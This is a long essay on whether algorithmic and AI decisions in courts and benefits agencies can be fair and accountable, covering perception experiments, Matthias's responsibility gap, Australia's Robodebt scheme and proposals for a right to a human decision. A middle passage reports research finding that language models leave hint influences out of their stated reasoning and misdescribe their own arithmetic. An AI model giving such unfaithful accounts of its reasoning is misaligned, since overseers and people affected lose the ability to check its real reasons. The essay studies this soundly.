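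Psychologists have studied fairness by asking people what feels fair. People want a say partly because it might change the result. But they also rate a procedure as fairer when they could speak, even if they had little influence, as long as they feel that someone listened. This is apparently because being asked acknowledges them as members of the community. Reasons also matter, mostly to people who lose, who want specific reasons that sound sincere. Research also suggests that people obey the law partly because they regard it as fair, so they may be less willing to obey a court that seems unfair, even if it is fair.

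Chen and colleagues tested whether any of this carries over to machines. In their first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man named John Smith. John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, or bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The stories varied in three other ways:

- **Decision-maker:** a human or an algorithm, each of which the story described as highly competent.
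- **Hearing:** John could present his case in person, or the decision relied on the file. With the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.
- **Interpretability:** the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.297 points and an interpretable decision added 0.305. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 people, and had similar results. The algorithm scored 0.578 points lower than the human, a hearing added 0.287 and interpretability added 0.295.

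According to the abstract, a hearing and interpretability "reduce the human-AI fairness gap", but this holds only when an algorithm that provides both is compared with a human judge who provides neither. Both features also raised the ratings of human judges, by about as much. In the second experiment, a hearing added 0.355 points with a human judge and 0.226 with an algorithm, a difference small enough to be chance. If a court gives everyone a hearing and a clear explanation, the human judge stays about half a point ahead. An algorithm with both features gains 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap, and participants rated it about as fair as a human judge with neither.

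That lopsided comparison may still be the realistic one for a benefits agency. Officials often decide from the file alone because they have no time to telephone anyone, whereas a program could interview every late claimant at little cost. The woman might then be choosing between a machine that interviews her and an official who decides without speaking to her.

The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. In the first experiment, an algorithm that sentenced a defendant for manslaughter got an average rating of about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused a camera refund got about 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. The gap between human and machine was not significantly larger in sentencing than in the refund case, although sentencing calls for moral judgment and the refund depended on whether a lens had a smudge. If people objected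 to machines mainly because machines cannot judge morally, we would expect a bigger difference.

Participants also said how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to speak. From these answers, Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. If that is right, most people thought the algorithm would get more cases wrong, even though the story had called it highly accurate, and were not applying the inner-state view.

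These percentages may be misleading. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which nobody can check. For example, people who dislike the idea of a robot judge may rate it lower on every question. And "thoroughness" meant considering all the relevant facts, so a participant who suspected that the algorithm would ignore John's family might have given it a low thoroughness rating out of concern about compassion.

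### Newer experiments and algorithm aversion

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) later looked more closely at explanations. They gave 4,250 people in Germany three stories about public decisions: whether an asylum seeker may move closer to his sister, whether a child gets a place at a nearby bilingual nursery, and whether a student gets into a master's programme. A human or an automated system made each decision, and the participants saw one of five kinds of explanation.

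One group got no reasons, and another got only a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations. A third group saw the general rule. The last two groups saw the rule applied to the case, one with a causal explanation and the other with a counterfactual one. In the benefits case, a causal explanation might be that the payments stopped because the form arrived on day forty-two. A counterfactual explanation might be that the payments would have continued if the form had arrived by day thirty. Counterfactual explanations suit data-driven systems because a programmer can try different inputs until the result changes, even when nobody can trace how the system reached the original result.

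Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons about the particular case than when they came with abstract reasons or none. Unlike the hearing in the American experiments, these reasons improved the perceived fairness of the automated system more than that of the human. They narrowed the gap considerably and in some cases effectively closed it. One possible explanation is that people already assume a human official has looked at their case, but need evidence that a machine has. The result suggests that the complaint about strangers is partly a complaint about not being given reasons. An agency that refers to the particular case in its letter may satisfy people who would have resented a bare score. European law now gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but doesn't specify what form it must take.

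Another way to close the gap is to involve a person. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) found that participants rated fully automated public decisions the least fair. They rated machine predictions with a great deal of human involvement the most fair, above decisions by humans alone. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants a similar question about courts. The gap disappeared when a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the judge barely scrutinised it.

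The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. An earlier version, with more than 4,800 observations, also found that Black participants saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts to begin with (summarised for a seminar by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, ACLE, 2025). D'Amato guessed in 1977 that law might seem more impartial if computers replaced judges, since the public suspects judges of bias. On average Americans seem to think the opposite, but his guess is closer to the views of people with more reason to distrust the courts.

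Researchers call a preference for human decision-makers over algorithms *algorithm aversion*. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that the term covers three situations. People may prefer the human even though the algorithm is known to perform better, which looks like a serious mistake. They may prefer the human when nobody knows which performs better, which may or may not be a mistake. Or they may prefer the human when the human is better, which is sensible.

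Sunstein and Gaffe trace aversion to algorithms to several causes. People want to stay in control, dislike the idea of being judged by an algorithm, credit human experts with special knowledge, do not know why algorithms perform well, and forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. The last is hard to defend if the errors do equal damage, although one could argue that a person can be sorry for a mistake. Wanting control or objecting to being judged by a machine need not involve any false belief about performance, so neither is obviously a mistake, even when the algorithm is more accurate.

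The preference for human decision-makers is also far from universal. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people favoured automated decisions in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Some people may prefer a machine because they think a human would give them a worse deal.

None of these experiments let participants argue their case with a language model, and John Smith's computer in 2020 only transcribed what he said. A current model could ask him follow-up questions and mention his answers in its reasons. The studies of sympathetic replies suggest that this would make people feel heard, but that knowing they were talking to a machine would reduce the benefit. The model would also give the agency fluent, individual reasons for every refusal, the kind Henning and Langenbach found most effective. But those reasons might not be the real ones, so people could think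 the decision fairer because of a false account of it.

### Whether seeming fair is evidence of being fair

If the woman and everyone like her came to regard automated decisions as perfectly fair, their opinion would be evidence of some kinds of fairness but not others.

It would reveal almost nothing about the pattern across groups. A member of group A who is entitled to payments but loses them cannot know that her risk was 40% and someone else's was 10%. John Smith's readers each saw one case, with no record of any others. They guessed at the algorithm's accuracy, and those guesses explained their ratings more than anything else did.

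Perceptions are more relevant to procedure. A hearing is partly meant to show someone respect, and if nearly everyone who goes through a procedure feels insulted by it, something has probably gone wrong. People who have been through it also notice things that its designers miss. But the experiments mostly surveyed onlookers reading about someone else, and a procedure can be designed to make people feel respected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could hold long hearings that never change a result, or issue soothing but untrue explanations.

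The 2026 finding about brief human review illustrates this danger, which Chen and colleagues call human-washing. A nominal human presence may lead people to accept a substantively flawed algorithmic process. The story in these experiments described the review as brief, yet participants still rated the procedure about as fair as an all-human court. Perhaps they think it matters who has the final say, even if that person does little with it. But if people approve equally whether the judge studies the recommendation or glances at it, their approval can't be used to judge how careful the review is.

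Critics of AI judges sometimes rely on perceptions too. A feature in The Nation (April 2026) argued that robot judges compute rather than deliberate, and so cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The claim about the feeling is doubtful, because a hearing before an algorithm did raise fairness ratings, and a case that rests on how people feel will fail if their feelings change. The claim about deliberation could still be true, but it is a version of the inner-state view and has to be defended separately.

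The comparison with human judges has the same weakness. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* considers the argument that human minds are biased and inscrutable too, so AI might be an improvement, and answers that using AI in the courts can damage people's perception of a fair trial. That is a good reason for courts to be careful, but it doesn't establish whether trials that use AI are actually less fair.

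The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Chen and colleagues quote, notes that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one, because the judge would remember. An auditor can do this with software thousands of times. The same method offers a more direct test of hearings. The agency could run a sample of cases through the software again without what the claimants said, and count how many decisions change. If almost none do, the hearings are a sham, even if they score well in a survey. It is much harder to know whether an official's hearings are a sham too, because he cannot forget the woman's account of the weeks in hospital and decide her case again without it.

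## Accountability: who can answer for a decision

If the woman whose form was late suspects that nobody considered what she said at her hearing, she needs someone to ask. According to a slide from a 1979 presentation at IBM, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces the slide and notes that computers now make high-stakes decisions in more and more fields.

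Whether the slide's conclusion follows depends on what accountability involves. It has four steps:

1. Someone attributes the decision to a person or an organisation.
2. That person or organisation explains it.
3. A forum, such as a court, an ombudsman or a parliament, judges the explanation.
4. Consequences follow, such as a corrected decision, compensation, an apology or a punishment.

When a language model stops someone's payments, the first three steps can look much as they would with an official. Records show which model and instructions produced the letter, the model can generate reasons, and a tribunal can decide whether those reasons are good enough in law. The clearest failure comes at the fourth step, because the model loses nothing it values when its developers correct or withdraw it. It can print an apology, but it does not take on the obligation to the other person that someone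 accepts when she admits a wrong and apologises.

This matters less if the consequences are meant to prevent a repeat than if they are meant to give a wrongdoer what he deserves, as with the military robots that could respond to blame but not suffer. Changing the software may prevent repeats better than reprimanding an official, who can ignore the reprimand. The threat of consequences also affects the second step, because an official who could lose her job for lying to a tribunal has a reason to tell the truth. A model has no such reason, so the tribunal needs another way to check the model's account.

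### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Shany proposes a right to explanations that a layperson can understand and that reflect the actual "reasons" behind the output. He concedes that good explanations may not be possible yet. If so, agencies would have to choose between giving up sophisticated systems and using them without being able to explain properly how they work.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether models report what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. A model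 that assesses benefit claims might likewise be swayed by a claimant's spelling and give reasons that never mention it.

Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

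Newer models may do better, particularly if they have a workspace like the one Gurnee and colleagues reported. But a model can still leave available information out of its account, so someone would have to test for this in the model an agency uses.

Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. An official who dislikes a claimant's accent may cite a missed deadline to justify refusing the claim. In many appeals this makes no difference, because the tribunal asks only whether the stated reasons justify the decision. If the form was late and the agency had no duty to accept it, the refusal may stand whatever the official's motive. The real cause matters when the complaint is about discrimination or bad faith, and a fluent but false explanation is most harmful in those cases. A tribunal can question an official about her motives. When software made the decision, rerunning it with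 the suspected detail changed is probably a better test, but this requires access to the system, which claimants usually lack.

### The gap that Matthias described

Even a perfectly honest explanation of a decision doesn't settle who should answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can answer for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that it is just to hold people responsible only for what they controlled, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

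A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its maker can't predict what it will do, and so can't tell the user. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, in ways the manufacturer could neither foresee nor prevent. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, and a machine that learns by trial and error must make some mistakes in order to learn. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of cases, the responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does.

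Matthias's best examples are systems that keep learning while they work. A language model in ordinary use doesn't, so the agency could test it on thousands of old files before it decided any live cases. The agency would then know how often the model wrongly stops payments, but not whose payments it would wrongly stop. Matthias thinks figures of this kind don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But a manager who adopts a system knowing that it wrongly cuts off one entitled claimant in ten has control over that choice, and is responsible for it just as if she had told her staff to leave every tenth letter unread. Matthias says in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. His argument shows that nobody chose to refuse this particular woman, but someone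 may still have to answer for the refusal.

### Sparrow's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines a case in which the machine has not simply gone wrong. An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, he would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

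- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it really makes its own decisions, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out. But if it chose the target itself, he would be punished for a choice he did not control.
- The machine could be locked up or destroyed, but Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering. It would have to be suffering of a kind that we would regret, and owe the machine something for, if it turned out to be innocent.

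Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who decides for himself whom to shoot but is too young to answer for it. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because respect for enemies requires at least that someone can accept responsibility for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who that is and why they were killed.

The argument against blaming the officer depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow acknowledges that if it only means unpredictable, the officer is like one who fires long-range artillery and is responsible for the shells that land off target. The officer is excused only if the machine chooses its targets in some fuller sense, which Sparrow admits "must remain somewhat mysterious". The software in a benefits agency is unpredictable, but it probably doesn't choose anything in that fuller sense, so for now the agency is responsible for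 its errors, as the artillery officer is for stray shells. This could change if Semler is right that a system without feelings could be a moral agent. Such a system might truly make its own decisions, but on Sparrow's view it still could not be punished for them.

### Many hands

With most software, it is hard in practice to hold anyone accountable because too many people had some control. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, and identified it as one of four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. The others are that developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and that companies own software without being liable for the harm it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, reconsidered all four barriers for machine learning.

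Several people may have contributed to the decision to refuse the woman. A company trained the model, a contractor adapted it, a manager told the model to apply the regulations strictly, a lawyer approved the instruction and an official posted the letter. Each can truthfully say that the payments would have continued if one of the others had acted differently. No single person controlled the result, but several could have foreseen that a strict instruction would hurt parents with sick children.

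Before a system goes live, the agency can deal with much of this by naming a senior official to answer for its decisions. That official could receive the test results, accept responsibility in writing for the known error rates and have the power to switch the system off. The official needs that power, because otherwise they would just be taking the blame for errors they could not prevent.

Matthias's later remarks are more about power than unpredictable machines. The Irish Times (2023) reports him as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If he is right, it is often possible to work out who should answer for a decision, and the hard part is making them do it.

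### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, an organisation that deploys a system pays for the damage the system does, whether or not anyone was careless. The woman would have to show that the software wrongly stopped her payments and that this cost her money, but she would not have to find out which of the many people involved made the mistake, or prove that anyone could have foreseen it. Matthias noted that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Strict liability instead charges that cost to whoever gains from using the system.

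Shany's proposed right to accountability would add duties that apply before any harm occurs. Everyone involved in designing, supplying, using or overseeing a system would have to assess its risks, test it before launch, keep it under review and handle complaints. People harmed by it could obtain a ruling from a court or another body that their rights had been violated, and could enforce a remedy. Shany suggests strict liability in some cases and a reversed burden of proof in others, where the agency would have to show that it had not caused the harm.

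He also proposes limits. Where the law shields companies that follow the best industry standards, a compensation fund or something comparable should offset that protection. When an organisation is liable, its payment should reflect how predictable the harm was and how hard the organisation tried to prevent it. This last limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of his proposal, because the less predictable a system is, the less its victims would receive, which would bring back part of Matthias's gap.

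An organisation that is liable for mistakes may also choose to pay for them rather than prevent them. Suppose software saves the agency $100 a case compared with an official, but wrongly stops payments in one case in fifty, which costs the family $3,000. Compensating every family would cost an average of $60 a case, so the agency would still save money by using the software. If only a third of the families claimed, the average would fall to $20. Taxpayers fund a public agency's budget, so the people who chose the software may lose nothing.

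Courts and parliaments hold states and companies to account every day, even though organisations have no feelings. A benefits agency can give reasons, appear in court, pay damages and change its rules. The IBM slide's conclusion therefore does not follow from its premise. A printed formula cannot be accountable either, so we hold the agency that applies it to account.

A defender of the inner-state view can reply that an agency answers only through its staff, who can feel shame and fear dismissal. That seems right, and it means software can't replace everyone. But accountability then requires only that people with authority over the system answer for it, not that a person make every decision.

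### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail badly even when the software is simple and the people in charge are easy to identify. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits by averaging people's income. According to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, it unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

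Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures could cover a whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. His annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if he failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, he appears to owe 0.5 × A$900 × 13 = A$5,850. He owes nothing, but to prove it he may have to find payslips from years earlier.

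The scheme was unlike Matthias's lift because it learned nothing from data, and anyone who knew the formula could predict its results. An employee at the agency could have explained the arithmetic to the man in a few minutes. But the government needed to explain why it thought it could lawfully demand money based on an average, and only senior officials could do that.

Some of those officials misled the people who asked. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. It also found that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. Independent member of parliament Kate Chaney's statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026)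 identifies Withnell as a former general manager in the Department of Human Services and Wilson as a former deputy secretary of Social Services. Accountability therefore broke down at the second step, and the forum responsible for the third had false information.

In July 2023, a royal commission called the Robodebt scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal. In a sealed section of its report, it referred six people to the anti-corruption commission. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five bureaucrats and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, then opened an investigation in April 2025. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the bureaucrats, Withnell and Wilson, and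 no corrupt conduct by the other four people, including Morrison.

It did not refer either official to prosecutors. The admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during the investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings. Protecting what witnesses say can make it easier to get an explanation but harder to punish anyone afterwards.

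The financial consequences have been larger. In 2021 the Federal Court approved an A$112 million settlement. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that it also required the government to consent to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records a second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, that provides another A$475 million in compensation on top of refunded and cancelled debts. The first payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

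### What compensation leaves out

About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement averages A$3,800 each and comes several years after the debts. Some people went without food because of the scheme, and others took their own lives. Repaying a false debt with interest cannot do much for the families of those who died.

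The two settlements also suggest that fair compensation depends on a proper explanation. SBS reports that the 2021 settlement did not take account of information the royal commission later uncovered. Once that information was public, the government agreed to pay a further sum more than four times as large. If the first settlement had ended the matter, the victims would also have learned less about why it happened.

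The best evidence that people wanted more than money is their response to the anti-corruption commission's initial refusal to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the commission said it could not impose sanctions and that an investigation would bring no individual remedy to those who had suffered. The body that oversees the commission still received more than 1,300 complaints in its first year, and according to Brown, in *Robodebt*, 1,164 of them were about this decision. Some complainants may not have been victims of the scheme, but they were asking for an investigation that could not pay anyone, so they were probably not seeking compensation.

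In 2017, the benefits agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother from Melbourne. In Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026), she objects to the decision not to seek criminal charges. Her complaint is about punishment, which strict liability is not designed to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly argues that concentrating on who must pay overlooks answerability, the duty to explain what one did. Liability compensates people for losses reasonably well, but someone still has to explain the decision and face the people it harmed.

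Involving a person does not guarantee that someone can answer for a decision. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, describes an algorithmic tool that the Australian government uses to decide how much home care older people receive. The tool has often underestimated what they need, and the human assessors are not allowed to correct its results. An older person can ask her assessor why she gets so little help, but the assessor did not make the decision.

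## The reply that outcomes are what matter

An older Australian who gets too little home care can complain that her assessor cannot answer for the tool's result, or that the result is wrong. On the outcome view, the second complaint is the serious one. If the tool judged people's needs more accurately than assessors do, more of them would get suitable care, and it would be strange to take that away because the tool lacks an assessor's inner life.

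### Volokh's test for an artificial judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies this reasoning to courts, starting with interpreters. Human interpreters make mistakes, so he argues that a court should switch to software once its mistakes are no more frequent or serious than an average interpreter's, whether or not the software really understands the witness. He thinks the same goes for judges.

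He names his test after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as an average judge's do. It only has to match an average judge because that is who it would replace. But a program for the Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appellate judges who are candidates for that job.

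Volokh tests legal opinions for persuasiveness rather than correctness because experts disagree about which result is right, and one expert may find several results defensible. Each member of the panel can still say whether an opinion convinced her that its result was legally correct, whatever she takes "correct" to mean. Volokh argues that if a program keeps convincing her, she can hardly call it bad at judging. For questions of fact, he tests accuracy instead. The contestants watch recorded testimony from witnesses, some of them lying or mistaken, in cases where the organisers know what happened.

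He bases the program's design on the same idea. For each possible result, the program writes the most persuasive opinion it can and estimates how persuasive that opinion is. It then adopts the result whose opinion scores highest. In the case of the woman who sent her form late, it would draft the best decision it could for accepting the form and another for refusing it, then issue the one it rates more persuasive.

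Volokh applies the same argument to compassion. He distinguishes compassionate judgments from compassionate judges, and accepts that a machine may be unable to be compassionate. But the organisers can ask the panel which decisions are wisest and most compassionate, as well as most legally sound. If the program wins that contest too, he thinks we have what we wanted from a compassionate judge. Similarly, he values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility because they help to produce fair and sound results.

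A program that writes well could do well on the test without deciding cases well. Suppose that in close cases it can convince 80% of readers of either result, provided they read only that opinion. It could then toss a coin to choose each result and still persuade 80% of the panel, while a careful judge who writes badly persuades 60%. Volokh answers a related worry about manipulation by pointing out that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, but in court judges usually hear a lawyer for the other side as well. The organisers could remove much of the problem by also showing the panel the program's best opinion for the opposite result.

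A panel that sees only opinions also cannot tell what produced them. Volokh accepts that the program's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its decision, and says that human judges often do not know their own reasons either. He would test for prejudice separately, by giving the program the same case again with the witness's race or sex changed.

Volokh worries more about hacking and hidden flaws. One program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so someone could gain far more by tampering with it than by bribing one judge. Particular words in a brief might change its ruling for no good reason, and a rich litigant with access to the program could try thousands of versions of a brief to find those words. A panel reading a handful of opinions would probably miss such a flaw. Volokh doubts that these dangers rule out artificial judges altogether, but his conclusion depends on adequate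 protection against them.

In 2019 this was a thought experiment about software that did not exist. Language models now write fluent legal opinions, so someone could run the contest. Posner and Saran came close in their experiments, but they compared the models' results with judges' results and did not ask a panel which opinions it found convincing.

### Four possible grounds for a right to a human

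Even if a program passed Volokh's test, a person might still have a right to refuse it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq asks what could justify such a right. He takes it to be a right to have a human step in after the system has classified a particular person, since humans already take part in every automated decision by designing the system and choosing the data it learns from. He considers this right for decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail.

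One possible ground for preferring human decision-makers is accuracy. American courts promise a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision for everyone. Huq thinks the evidence often favours software for tasks that both people and software can do. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, which estimated that following a model's predictions could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Software's errors may still fall more heavily on one group than another, but he points out that human decisions have this problem too.

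Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai make a more cautious comparison in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022). They argue that human decisions also follow a kind of procedure, one impaired by fatigue, poor memory, prejudice and groupthink. They want officials to ask, for each use, whether software would demonstrably improve on the existing process. This test is easier to defend than a general claim that software decides better, and it might give an agency with unusually good officials reason to keep them.

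A second ground is that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that a human hearing always shows more respect. A claimant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in a few minutes or take a dislike to her. Some people would find a machine less humiliating, perhaps including the claimant who is frightened of official letters. Huq also considers the hope for mercy, but argues that it cannot support a right because nobody is entitled to mercy.

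These replies do not quite address Susienka's later argument that someone should bear the moral weight of a life-changing decision, because that argument applies even to a person who takes no part in the process and expects no leniency.

Taking part may also matter because it corrects mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq objects that a reviewer who corrects some errors like Taylor's will also overturn correct decisions. He imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor", whose claim the system correctly refused but who appeals with a false story.

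As an invented example, suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and so do 300 of the others. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time overturns 48 of the wrong refusals, but also 60 of the correct ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 112.

Huq also cites real examples. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, nearly doubling in some places. Studies have found that when probation officers changed risk ratings, they made predictions less accurate. The policy scholar Ben Green also doubts that human oversight works well, though he is more critical of the software than Huq is.

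But counting errors settles the matter only if all errors are equally bad. If stopping a family's rightful income is twice as bad as paying someone who is not entitled, the appeals in the invented example reduce the harm from 200 units to 164, so they are worth having. Huq is right that undeserved payments have a cost, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But the error rate can't show whether that cost justifies refusing a hearing, which is a judgment about values.

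He would rather improve the system for everyone than correct cases one at a time. That seems right for a fault in the training data, because the fault would otherwise keep producing wrong decisions, but it does little for a person who has already lost her housing assistance.

A third possible ground is that the state should give reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a system's designers had reasons for building it as they did. But the designers' reasons do little to help someone who wants to know why her own payments stopped.

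On individual treatment, he borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. One person looks at it and sees blue, while another, outside the room, believes it is blue because it usually is. Both may be right, but only the first person's belief would have been different if the screen had been red. This difference matters when the state penalises people for what they have done. If the state relies on statistics about people like them, behaving well will not protect them, and the penalty will not deter anyone.

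Huq thinks deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no complaint of her own. This is hard to accept, because a person who obeyed the law and was penalised anyway has an obvious complaint. His stronger point is that most current systems predict the future, which no one can check yet. But the benefits agency's risk score is about whether a claimant is entitled now, so it is more like guessing the colour of a screen that someone could check.

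The last ground concerns effects on society. Automation makes it cheaper for the state to use its power, which could encourage overuse, and it may give more power to governments and large companies that already have a lot. It could also slow the development of law if nobody is left to reinterpret the rules. Huq takes these concerns seriously but thinks an individual right is the wrong remedy. Privacy law, for example, relies heavily on individual consent, yet people routinely give up their data for small rewards. He expects regular audits, or direct limits on concentrated power, to do more than scattered requests for a human decision-maker.

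### A better machine, and an exception

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Besides being statistically calibrated, the system must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet the industry's usual performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. Under such a right, Catherine Taylor could have demanded a more reliable background check, but not a person to conduct it. Her protection would depend on the standards, which could be low if most systems in the industry are poor.

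Huq also makes exceptions. He writes in the introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision* that machines should not make decisions involving "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He would exclude them too where nobody has a good measure of what the system is supposed to predict, which may be true of teaching quality.

Huq concedes a great deal by making an exception for moral questions, since he acknowledges that many questions in civil and criminal courts have a moral component. Choosing a sentence plainly has one, and so does deciding whether to excuse a mother who spent the month in hospital with her child. Advocates of human decision-makers care most about cases like these, so in practice Huq often agrees with them. Even bail is only partly a matter of prediction. Someone must still decide whether a 20% chance of missing court justifies locking a defendant up. A legislature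 could set a cut-off for software to apply, but then people would have made the moral judgment in advance for every defendant.

Huq presents the exception as a technical limit, which will last "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". When he wrote, governments mostly used machine learning to predict a measurable result from past data, and such programs could not consider a claimant's excuse. A language model can, and will readily give a moral opinion about it. If the limit was only technical, it is now weaker than Huq expected. Anyone who wants to keep the exception needs a reason why a competent machine should not make moral decisions, but Huq's main argument is that the usual reasons for insisting on a human fail.

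### The New York bail study

Huq's evidence for the accuracy of software includes *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how strong the argument from outcomes can be and how hard it is to prove. The data covered more than 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers had a clear outcome to predict. They trained an algorithm on facts such as the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race.

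Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed appearances. The researchers also found that similar gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

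However, nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. An algorithm might recommend releasing a man because released defendants with the same record usually returned to court. But the judge may have jailed him because of something the record left out, such as a remark in court that he was about to leave the country. If judges often act on information like this, the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with the same records, and the simulation's results are too optimistic.

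Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who receive much the same mix of cases. Suppose that of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90 and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 miss court. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90, whose behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm choose ten more to jail. If only nine of the remaining 80 missed court, the algorithm has done better than the strict judges, and no one has had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The method works only for jailing more people than lenient judges do, so the promise of a much smaller jail population still depends on assumptions about defendants whom even those judges would not release.

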